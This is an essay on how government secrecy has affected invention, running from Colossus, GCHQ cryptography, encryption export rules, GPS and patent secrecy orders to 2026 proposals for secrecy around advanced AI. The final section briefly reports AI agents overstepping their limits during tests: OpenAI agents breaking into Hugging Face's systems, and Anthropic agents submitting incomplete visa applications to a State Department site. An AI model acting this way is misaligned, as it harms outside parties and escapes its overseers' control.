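Historians doubt that British computing as a whole lost much to the secrecy around Colossus. Max Newman, whose section had used the Colossus machines, moved to the University of Manchester in 1945 and set up a computing project. In June 1948 Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn, working at Manchester, became the first people to run a program stored in a computer's electronic memory. In 1951 the electrical company Ferranti was selling a machine based on their work, and the catering company Lyons began using a computer it had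 built for its own office work. British businesses had computers years before Soviet factories could buy them.

The secrecy did little harm partly because people who knew about Colossus were free to work on other computers. Newman and Alan Turing could not describe the machine, but they knew that thousands of valves could work together reliably, which many engineers doubted. The Americans were also more open about their work. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended lectures on the ENIAC and its successor in Philadelphia in 1946, and by 1949 he had a computer running in Cambridge. Quist cites a claim that the American decision to release wartime research on computers and microwaves in 1946 significantly increased the country's lead in both.

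Colossus was a specialised machine that did not store its program in memory, so its design would have taught engineers less than the American plans did. The greater loss may have been Flowers's team, who had more experience of large digital electronics than almost anyone else and mostly returned to telephone work. The Post Office had a damaged network to repair, and might have kept them on that work even without the secrecy.

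### Encryption at GCHQ

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, later made a discovery that it hardly used. At the time, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, and getting keys safely to thousands of military users was slow and expensive. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that sharing a key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could announce one key for locking messages and keep secret a different key for unlocking them. Ellis said he got the idea from an anonymous wartime Bell Labs paper on scrambling telephone calls.

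Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, found a practical method in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. All three papers were classified, as GCHQ documents normally were.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in the United States in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced the same method as Cocks's the next year. GCHQ did not acknowledge that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The secrecy had protected an advantage for three or four years, then mainly hidden GCHQ's priority for another twenty.

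GCHQ had good reasons not to use its discovery of public-key cryptography at once. The calculations were slow on the computers of the early 1970s, and the agency already had a working system for distributing keys. The American researchers were instead thinking about how strangers could do business over a computer network, and this led them to digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The GCHQ group does not seem to have seen this use, and companies, banks and software developers found many others.

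Britain did not necessarily lose an industry by keeping public-key encryption secret. There was no web to protect until the 1990s, and British law would probably not have allowed a patent on the mathematics even if GCHQ had published it in 1973. The world got the method a few years later than it might have. The case is better evidence that a closed agency can miss the importance of its own discovery than that keeping one secret is expensive.

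### American export limits on encryption

Once encryption was public, the American government tried to limit its export. Until 1996 it kept encryption software on the same weapons list as missiles, and exporters needed a State Department licence. From 1992 companies could easily get approval to export programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a large organisation to search. American customers could buy 128-bit encryption. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, and new rules in January 2000 largely ended the limit on key length for ordinary commercial software.

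US export limits on encryption were meant to keep foreign messages readable by the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ. How well this worked is secret. Foreigners could partly avoid the limits by writing their own programs. Two Australians wrote the free encryption library that much of the web came to depend on. The limits also did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned the source code of an American encryption program from books.

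Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as academic work. He argued that the rules prevented him from teaching it or discussing it at conferences. Mark and Scher recount that a district court agreed with him in 1996, treating software as a form of speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program meant for machines rather than people. The case never became a binding precedent, but it still gave the government a reason to retreat.

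The weak encryption did little measurable harm at the time, but it remained in the software. Web browsers and servers had to support an "export" mode so that American sites could deal with foreign customers, and many still supported it long after 2000. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker positioned between a browser and a website tricked both into using the export mode. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number, which took several hours and cost about 100 dollars in rented computing. More than a third of secure sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable when the researchers first looked. They demonstrated the attack on the National Security Agency's public website.

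Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on the export version of Diffie and Hellman's method. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. The researchers did not find evidence that criminals had used either flaw widely, and browser makers quickly fixed their software. But the weakness that the government had meant for foreigners also affected Americans, and it outlasted the rule by fifteen years because it was built into a shared standard, which is much harder to change than a rule that an official applies licence by licence.

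### Commercial satellites

Satellite rules, by contrast, became stricter. In 1996 the Clinton administration put all commercial communications satellites under the Commerce Department. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed, and engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes had helped the Chinese review the failure without a licence. Congress feared that the advice had also improved Chinese missiles, since rockets and long-range missiles have much in common. A 1998 law moved the satellites back to the arms list from March 1999, along with their parts and technical data, however ordinary, and only Congress could reverse the change.

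The rule kept satellites containing American parts off Chinese rockets, so China's launch industry lost most of its foreign customers. By then, the engineers had already given their advice. China could still buy satellites. The French company Alcatel designed a model without American parts, and Chinese rockets launched it for Chinese customers from 2005.

American companies lost market share, though estimates of the loss vary. Industry figures put the American share of world revenue from making satellites at about 63% in the three years before the change and about 42% in the years after it. The industry also often quoted a fall from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but that comparison starts four years before the rule took effect.

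Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule. Customers order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change the percentages a lot. The telecommunications crash of 2001 reduced demand, and European manufacturers were merging and improving at the same time. The rule still gave buyers a reason to go elsewhere, because a licence could take months and a foreign customer could not always discuss technical problems with the manufacturer. The share figures probably understate the harm to American suppliers of small parts, who each lost a sale when a European satellite was built without American parts.

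In 2012 the State and Defense Departments reported that most communications satellites could safely leave the arms list. Congress let the president move them, and from November 2014 most returned to the Commerce Department's control. Exports to China remained banned. The satellites had been on the arms list for more than fifteen years, and in that time foreign companies had learned to build them without American parts.

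### GPS

The US Air Force kept control of the Global Positioning System (GPS) but shared a version of it with the public. It began developing GPS in the 1970s to guide weapons, ships and aircraft. The satellites broadcast a precise signal for the armed forces and a simpler one that anybody with a receiver can use. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, President Reagan promised civilian aviation free use of the system.

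From 1990 the US armed forces added errors to the civilian GPS signal to keep an enemy from using it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Civilian engineers soon found a way round this by placing a receiver at a known position and broadcasting the error to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service itself while the armed forces were still adding the errors.

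Civilian industry had already helped the armed forces in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Pentagon did not have enough military GPS receivers and bought several thousand commercial ones for the troops. For a time it also switched off the errors it added to the civilian signal, so that these receivers would work properly. The army could equip its soldiers quickly because companies were already making receivers for surveyors and sailors. This is a clear example of what Ding and Dafoe expect from a general-purpose technology.

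President Clinton permanently ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, which made civilian receivers roughly ten times as accurate. The armed forces kept their encrypted signal and worked on ways to jam the civilian one in a particular area. A state can separate users this way only if it can offer them different versions of the same technology, which is not possible with a bomb.

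RTI International, a research institute working for the American government, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought American private industry about $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017. The figure depends on the researchers' guesses about what other technologies might have provided in its place. It also covers all the benefits of GPS to industry, without isolating the effect of removing the errors in 2000. About 90% of the benefits came after 2010, more than 25 years after Reagan's promise, when smartphones and faster telephone networks made use of the signal.

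## Measured effects of secrecy on invention

The GPS estimate was an attempt to value what a country gains by sharing a technology. The loss from keeping one secret is harder to measure, because researchers cannot count inventions that never happened. They need to compare two similar groups, only one of which had to keep secrets. Governments seldom create such groups, so researchers have had to use whatever records happened to allow a comparison.

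### The paperwork of Soviet secrecy

In *Accounting for Secrets*, Harrison (2013) argues that Soviet secrecy worked like a tax on government business. Clerks logged every secret document when they typed, sent, received, counted and burned it, so each transfer created more work. The ledgers were secret too, so clerks had to account for them as well. When a new officer joined one department of the Lithuanian KGB in June 1965, he inherited 1,400 pages of filed documents and 2,600 pages of ledgers that recorded correspondence. The list of what he received was also secret and would have gone into the next inventory. American rules of the time normally let officials mention a classified document openly if the mention revealed nothing secret.

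Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, sorted 3,433 management files of the Lithuanian KGB by key words in the archive's catalogue to estimate the burden of secrecy. He excluded case files on individuals. Of the management files, 1,003 date from 1954 to 1982, after armed resistance to Soviet rule had ended. About 34% of these existed to keep track of secrets, compared with 20% for police work. In 1973, roughly 1,200 employees handled 1.3 million secret items, or about four per person each working day.

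For comparison, Harrison notes that London's Metropolitan Police spent about 5% of its budget on paperwork unrelated to particular incidents. The American departments of Defense, State and Justice spent 5.7 billion dollars on protecting classified information in 2010, about 3% of what he counts as the related staff costs. Both comparisons are loose because they set spending from the 2000s against a count of Cold War files. A file of inventories may have taken much less effort than a file of surveillance reports, but Harrison says he cannot tell. The office also seems to have burned most of its ledgers, so the true share could be higher than a third. An unusual batch of 249 ledgers from 1984 and 1985 survived, which is the main reason the share jumps to about 70% in the last Soviet years.

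A computer institute may not have spent a third of its effort on secrecy, as the KGB did, because few institutes can have had as many secrets. But every Soviet enterprise had a "first department" for secret papers, which the KGB supervised. Two design bureaus that wanted to exchange drawings would both have had to follow secrecy procedures, and they already had little reason to cooperate.

Secrecy rules also affected who could do the work. *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2014) describes the KGB as a kind of market regulator, tasked with preventing disclosures and disruption of the plan. It decided who got clearance, and people without it could not rise far. In 1973 and 1981 it refused about 7% of applicants in Lithuania, whereas Harrison thinks the average American refusal rate in 2011 was well below 5%. The Soviet figure excludes people who did not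 apply because they expected to be refused.

Harrison's book *Secret Leviathan* (2023) extends the argument from paperwork to the state's ability to get things done. He thinks a little secrecy helps a government by keeping out opportunists and troublemakers, but more of it makes officials slow, fearful and ignorant. Stalin went far beyond the most efficient level because secrecy also kept him safe. Åslund (2023), reviewing the book for EH.Net, accepts most of this but doubts that any secrecy is productive, noting that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the 18th century and have very capable governments. Those countries still keep military secrets, so the example weakens Harrison's claim without refuting it. There is better evidence that heavy secrecy does harm. By Brezhnev's time most members of the Politburo could not see the defence budget, so those who put off Glushkov's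 computer network in 1970 would have found it hard to compare its price with what the armed forces were spending on their own networks.

### American patents in the Second World War

Patent records are a more direct measure of invention. In July 1940 Congress let the American patent office issue secrecy orders, which forbade inventors to disclose an invention and delayed the patent indefinitely. Examiners sent any application that seemed to concern defence to a special committee, where reviewers from four agencies could read it, and a single recommendation for secrecy was enough to impose an order. The inventor got a standard letter and could not appeal, but could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. From 1941, anyone who broke an order risked two years in prison.

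The US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications. In radar, the share reached 61% of applications in the peak year. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled nearly all the orders at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this sudden end to study the orders' effects. Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and matched them with a database of nearly 2.5 million patents. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose orders stayed in force. He also had 13,131 patents that reviewers had examined and let through. These make a better comparison group than patents in general because they too had been thought sensitive.

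One of his tests covers firms that had patents before the war and received at least one secrecy order during it. He compared firms that had most of their wartime applications in a field made secret with firms that had only a few. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in a firm's chance of filing any patent in the field, relative to its record in the early 1930s, if the share of its applications made secret rose from none to all.

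| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without a government research contract | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With a government research contract | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −21.7 | −18.1 | −17.9 |

The figures for contractors and larger firms could be due to chance, but the effect on small firms was large. A small firm with half of its wartime patent applications in a field kept secret would have been about 33 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than one with hardly any kept secret. Firms without a government customer could neither sell nor publish the invention, and many did not return to the field even when they were free to.

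Such firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason patenting fell, because large firms are better able to rely on trade secrets and should then have cut their patenting most. His argument is reasonable, but patent data cannot settle the question.

### Sales and later inventions

To test whether secrecy orders kept products off the market, Gross searched five editions of the catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company that had more secrecy orders than any other firm. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers one company in one industry, and other firms may have sold substitutes.

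Gross also measured whether other inventors built on the secret patents, using citations in later patents. A simple comparison would be misleading because the reviewers picked out important inventions, and secret patents received about two and a half more citations than similar patents, which averaged 4.6. He therefore used the filing date, since an invention made secret in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 was released within months.

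Among firms without government research contracts, longer secrecy made a patent less likely to be cited later. Relative to ordinary patents of the same year and field, a secret patent filed in 1945 was 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than one filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. About 86% of patents in this group were cited at some point. Patents that reviewers examined but did not make secret showed no such pattern. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and later inventions cited secret and ordinary patents about equally. Gross calls this a lost generation of inventions, meaning that some follow-up ideas never appeared, though researchers did not forget the original ones.

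The result depends on separating firms with government research contracts from the rest, because the effect vanishes in the full sample. There is good reason to separate them, since contractors could get permission to show a secret invention to trusted suppliers, which made their secrecy less complete. The patent office did not print citations until February 1947, so the count excludes any follow-up inventions patented before then. Gross partly got around this by tracing new words from patent titles instead, with similar results, but he had only 561 words.

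The harm to whole fields is much less clear than the harm to firms. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than others before and after the war. They were also the most promising, so they might have grown faster still without the orders, and Gross draws no conclusion. He warns that longer secrecy could have had quite different effects. Even the earliest American orders delayed patents by about two and a half years on average, whereas Soviet designers of missile-defence computers could not publish for decades.

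### Did the orders keep the secrets?

Gross used the same new words to test whether the policy worked. He tracked 1,143 of them, nearly a hundred of which came from secret patents, in the full text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945 the words from secret patents were no more common than the others. In 1945 use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed high for at least ten years. In the scanned books, there was no such jump for words from patents that reviewers had let through. Gross concludes that the orders were fairly effective at keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

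This probably overstates the orders' effect. The government was also classifying its own work on radar and other weapons, so many of the words would have stayed out of print anyway. Counting words in books also cannot detect spying. According to his Soviet handler, Julius Rosenberg delivered a complete proximity fuse, a device that sets off a shell as it nears its target, at the end of 1944.

### Secrecy orders since 1951

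The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made secrecy orders permanent policy, but each order now expires after a year unless the agency that asked for it renews it, and inventors can appeal. The orders are also far rarer. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued 1,171 of them, about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications.

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) compared patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not. They measured follow-up inventions by citations and by how closely the text of later patents resembled the original. On both measures, the secret patents had far fewer follow-up inventions, and the shortfall continued after the orders ended. They describe this as a lost generation of inventions.

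Their finding seems to contradict Gross's simple comparison, in which secret patents had more citations than others. The difference probably comes from which inventions were made secret and for how long. Wartime reviewers restricted many promising inventions and released them within five years, while peacetime orders can be renewed repeatedly. But a peacetime order may also fall on an invention with few uses outside the armed forces, which civilians would have had little reason to build on anyway. Matching can account for a patent's field and date much more easily than for its usefulness to civilians. The researchers also cannot study patents that are still secret, which may have the longest delays.

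In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that mattered to the economy rather than to defence. Associations of lawyers and patent owners replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. These groups have a financial interest in patents, but Gross's results for small firms suggest their concerns had some basis.

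### Letting firms choose the problem

A government can also narrow the field of invention without classifying anything, by deciding in advance what it wants. The US Air Force did this for years in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives research contracts to small firms. One request, quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might use.

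*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Within each competition, it compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. These firms should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. An earlier version of the study used administrative data from 2003 to 2019.

Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win ordinary defence contracts outside the programme. Winning a conventional competition had none of these effects, but it made a firm more likely to win further contracts from the same programme, so the Air Force kept paying the same firms to answer the same kind of request.

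Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the open competitions also drew firms that were on average almost ten years younger and half as large, and less likely to have worked for the Defense Department before. Younger firms might do better with any award, but Howell and colleagues respond that conventional competitions also helped innovation when their topics were less specific, which suggests that the freedom to choose matters in itself. Some of the open programme's effect may also come from the attention it received because it was new. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, had worked for the Air Force on its investment in start-ups.

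The study is better evidence about military customers than about secrecy, because the Air Force published both kinds of request. But a closed sector almost has to work in the conventional way, with officers or ministries specifying what they want, because outsiders who do not know what the armed forces lack cannot offer to supply it.

The same researchers used patent records since 1976 to compare how often later inventors cited the large American defence contractors' patents with how often they cited other patents, and found that the contractors had lost ground. The Cato Institute, summarising the research, dates the defence sector's decline relative to the rest of the economy to the early 1990s, when a wave of mergers left far fewer companies. In a 2019 memo quoted in LSE's *Bottom up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021), the Pentagon complained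 that important new technologies came from "outside of the technologically isolated defense industrial base".

A relative decline can also mean that other companies improved. Software and electronics companies began to patent heavily in those years, mostly for civilian customers. Patents also undercount contractors' achievements because contractors do not publish their classified inventions, but this would explain the decline only if a growing share of their work had become secret. The mergers and the rise of civilian technology are likelier reasons, and neither has much to do with classification.

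### Why some secret projects succeed

Joseph and Poznansky's model, in which a researcher tests a risky idea without telling his manager, suggests the opposite. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project has a 5% chance of working and would be worth 100 if it did. In an open agency, a manager who approves a pilot study loses 10 to political trouble, whatever the result. Her expected gain is only 5, so she refuses.

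In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot himself, though the extra work and risk amount to a loss of 2 to him. If the pilot fails, he drops it without the manager hearing of it. If it succeeds, he shows her the results, and she can then approve a project that is worth 100 and costs 10. His expected gain is 5% of 90, minus 2, or 2.5. Both are better off, even though they want the same thing.

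This differs from the usual theory of managers and staff, in which employees hide things because their aims conflict with the manager's. Here the researcher will not spend his own resources on ideas he thinks worthless, so the ideas that reach the manager are better than average.

Joseph and Poznansky's two cases, CORONA and MKULTRA, were both CIA projects of the early Cold War. The CORONA satellites were designed to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and drop the film back to Earth in capsules. About a dozen attempts failed before one returned film in August 1960, and that film covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Newspapers reported the failed launches, but the government described them as part of a scientific programme called Discoverer, so outsiders could not attack the real project. President Eisenhower had approved CORONA by then, so this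 later secrecy protected it from Congress and the public. Joseph and Poznansky's model, however, is mainly about the stage before a superior has agreed.

The CIA's mind-control project, MKULTRA, began in 1953. Its researchers gave LSD to people who did not know they were taking it. One of them was Frank Olson, an Army scientist who died that November after falling from a hotel window. The tests on unwitting people continued into the 1960s. The check on bad experiments failed here because most of the harm fell on the subjects rather than the researchers, and secrecy kept anyone from objecting on the subjects' behalf. In 1973 the CIA destroyed most of the files, so nobody could properly judge the project's findings.

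Two cases can illustrate a model but not test it. Testing it would require a list of all the secret pilots, including those that researchers quietly dropped, and if the model is right, no such list exists. The two cases may also make secrecy look better than it is, because agencies like to release the history of their successes.

The Air Force competitions suggest that a researcher can sometimes get the same freedom without secrecy. In both settings, ideas come from below, and senior officials commit serious money only after seeing some results. The Air Force could do this openly because each award was small and one failed start-up was no scandal. Openness would hardly work for a spy satellite or for research that the public would condemn. The case for secrecy is much weaker when an agency can spread its money over many small projects.

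### What the enemy did not learn

None of these researchers could observe the main intended benefit of secrecy, which was keeping inventions from the enemy. That benefit depends on whether the enemy would otherwise have learned of an invention, whether they could have used it, and how long they would have needed to find it themselves. A reviewer at the American War Production Board said he asked whether an application could be useful to the enemy, but he had to guess the answer. Reviewers could cancel a secrecy order if the enemy turned out to have the technology already, but it was safer to leave the order in place. Records from one agency list 4,837 orders and only 311 cancellations before the general release.

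Harrison suggests inferring the value of Soviet secrecy from its cost, since rulers who put up with such a costly system must have thought it worth at least that much. This inference holds only if they knew the cost, and he found no sign that officials ever tried seriously to reduce it, although the Lithuanian KGB complained about the growing paperwork in 1974. It also measures only what secrecy was worth to the rulers, who were protecting themselves from their own citizens as well as the country from foreigners.

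The best evidence of a benefit from secrecy comes from single episodes where historians can read the other side's records, such as the German mistake over graphite. Even then, nobody can say how much further a German reactor would have got with the correct measurement, because the programme had little money and low priority.

Records from both sides can also show that a secret protected nothing because the enemy already knew it. By 1942 British scientists had found that bombers could blind German radar by dropping strips of metal foil, codenamed "Window". The government held it back for more than a year so that the Germans would not copy it and use it over Britain. German scientists had made the same discovery, and their leaders were keeping it secret for the same reason. British bombers first dropped the foil over Hamburg in July 1943, after flying for months without a defence that both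 sides knew about.

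## Proposals for state secrecy around advanced AI, and the position in 2026

The inventions that American officials kept secret in the Second World War were mostly things an enemy would still have had to manufacture. A trained AI model is easier to steal, because anyone who copies its weights, numbers that fit on a few disks, has the model, though running it still takes powerful computers. Since 2024 several people and bodies in the United States have proposed placing advanced AI under government secrecy, usually in an arrangement based on the Manhattan Project.

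### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known proposal. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He expected systems much smarter than people soon afterwards.

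He imagined contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that own the data centres, so the armed forces would not necessarily employ the researchers. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

He mainly argued that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights, because resisting it would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. He also thought that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing start-ups would be tempted to rush past safety problems.

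Aschenbrenner expected companies to sell civilian applications freely after the dangerous first period. He compared this with Boeing, which built bombers for the armed forces before using the technology for the 707 airliner. But Boeing was a private company that sold to both airlines and the air force, so it is a better example of military technology spreading to civilian products than of a state lifting secrecy.

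According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner also predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin wrote in December 2026 that the Chinese government could quite possibly be stealing American model weights, but he did not describe a confirmed theft.

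The second call came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, which sent lawmakers its annual report and *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) on 19 November 2024. Its top recommendation, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission asked for long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give their supplies priority. These are claims on resources, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project may have been more about money than secrecy.

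The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist writing a book about the race for superintelligence, objected that the Commission had called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". This matters because a state that starts a crash programme may cause the race it fears. The Commission has also proposed narrower controls, including a single agency to deal with Chinese evasion of export controls and sanctions, in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025).

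### For and against a single project

The US government might be able to create such a project without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of the supplies those contracts need. If the government used the law to take most of the advanced chips, it would in effect ban anyone else from training a leading model for as long as the claim lasted, even though a priority claim is normally the easiest kind of restriction to undo.

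*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a national project with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development in time. The table gives their ratings of four risks. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent authoritarian regime.

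| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries able to halt dangerous AI together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and a researcher with different views would reach different ones. The comparison between the second and third rows is useful even to somebody who doubts that extinction is likely. In Barnett and Scher's view, a national project improves on light regulation only by making misuse less likely, and it makes war and lock-in more likely. It would not make the systems easier to control, because a secret laboratory would face the same unsolved technical problems.

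Their last scenario requires security good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for governments to see one another's projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. If security were perfect, governments would lose that visibility and therefore their reason for restraint.

By 2026 people at both ends of American politics were discussing government ownership. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Republicans for their interest in government stakes in private companies, including AI companies. From the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he clarified that he had meant the state should seize the companies, not rescue their owners.

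Adam Thierer opposed all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that people call for central control during every major technological revolution, especially in information technology, and always for the same reasons. The Soviet experience with computers supports him, but governments had better grounds for controlling fissile material.

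Nationalisation alone would not determine whether civilians could use the technology, since a state-owned laboratory could publish its work and a private one could keep its work secret.

### Classifying research on the atomic model

A government project would make secrecy legally simple, because the government can already classify information that it owns or that contractors produce for it. But Mark and Scher find no existing law that would let an agency classify research that a company or university funds itself. They expect courts to apply the "major questions doctrine", which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before making a decision of great economic or political importance.

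One paper examines a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Acts, under which certain agencies could declare kinds of AI research secret, whoever had done it. Publishing that research would carry the same penalties as leaking other classified information. The paper finds that the Constitution would be a bigger obstacle to the scheme than the lack of a law.

A government order forbidding publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication is sure to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the case against *The Progressive* is the only one to have applied such a test to atomic information that was secret from birth. He sided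 with the government, but no higher court reviewed his ruling.

The government had an advantage in that case, because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI to be destructive. That became less true in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. But an attack by a running system is poor evidence that a paper about training methods would cause immediate damage.

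Weights would probably be easier to restrict than ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them in a readable programming language. The amendment probably does not cover weights, which are instructions to a machine and resemble the object code that the appeals court declined to protect in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case. Academic research would have the strongest protection.

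The government could also require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Courts are more lenient towards licensing if the rules are clear, decisions are quick and open to judicial review, and the government must justify refusals. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. A licensing agency could therefore act on future dangers, which a ban on publishing could hardly do.

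Ordinary rule-making would be slow for this purpose, as AI companies have been releasing new leading models every few months. The White House may take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may then take another 90 days to review the final version. That makes 210 to 240 days, plus drafting time. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions may need another 208 days, and then up to 60 for a final decision. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, and rules about military matters are already exempt from some of them.

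Even a good law would be hard to enforce. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence would reveal more secrets, as happened with Theodore Hall. AI secrets would also be easier to use than atomic ones, because a researcher can test many ideas on rented computers, whereas a physicist who learned an atomic secret still needed uranium.

### The position in December 2026

AI companies themselves introduced some of the most visible restrictions of 2026. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month and also limited access to it at first. The arrangement resembles the one for GPS in the 1990s, except that a private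 company chooses who gets the better version.

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip-maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with measures such as internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves room for later regulation, but it does not make the technology secret. External auditors would increase the number of outsiders who know how the systems work.

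On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's policy, and chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead it. Its vice chairs include the Pentagon's head of research and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and its members include the defence secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report, so its findings should arrive around the start of February 2027.

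Clayton has cited the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate banks and financial markets, as examples of how to manage risk. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the Force was also to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure. These details weigh against reading the involvement of an intelligence chief and so many defence officials as a sign that the government is preparing for secrecy.

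The Force's first known steps concern oversight. The conservative site RedState, in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), reports that the Force asked the president's scientific advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models and responsibility for them. The reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards.

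Clayton called for a reporting system, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted through the State Department's website during tests. He said companies were responsible for what their systems did.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Democratic representative Lori Trahan had already complained that the Force lacked congressional authority. According to Wiblin, an AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

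Wiblin thinks both parties would support requiring companies to secure their model weights and tightening export controls on chips. They might also support whistle-blower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress. The first two measures would make it harder for foreign governments to get the technology, while the other two would give Congress more information about what happens inside the companies.

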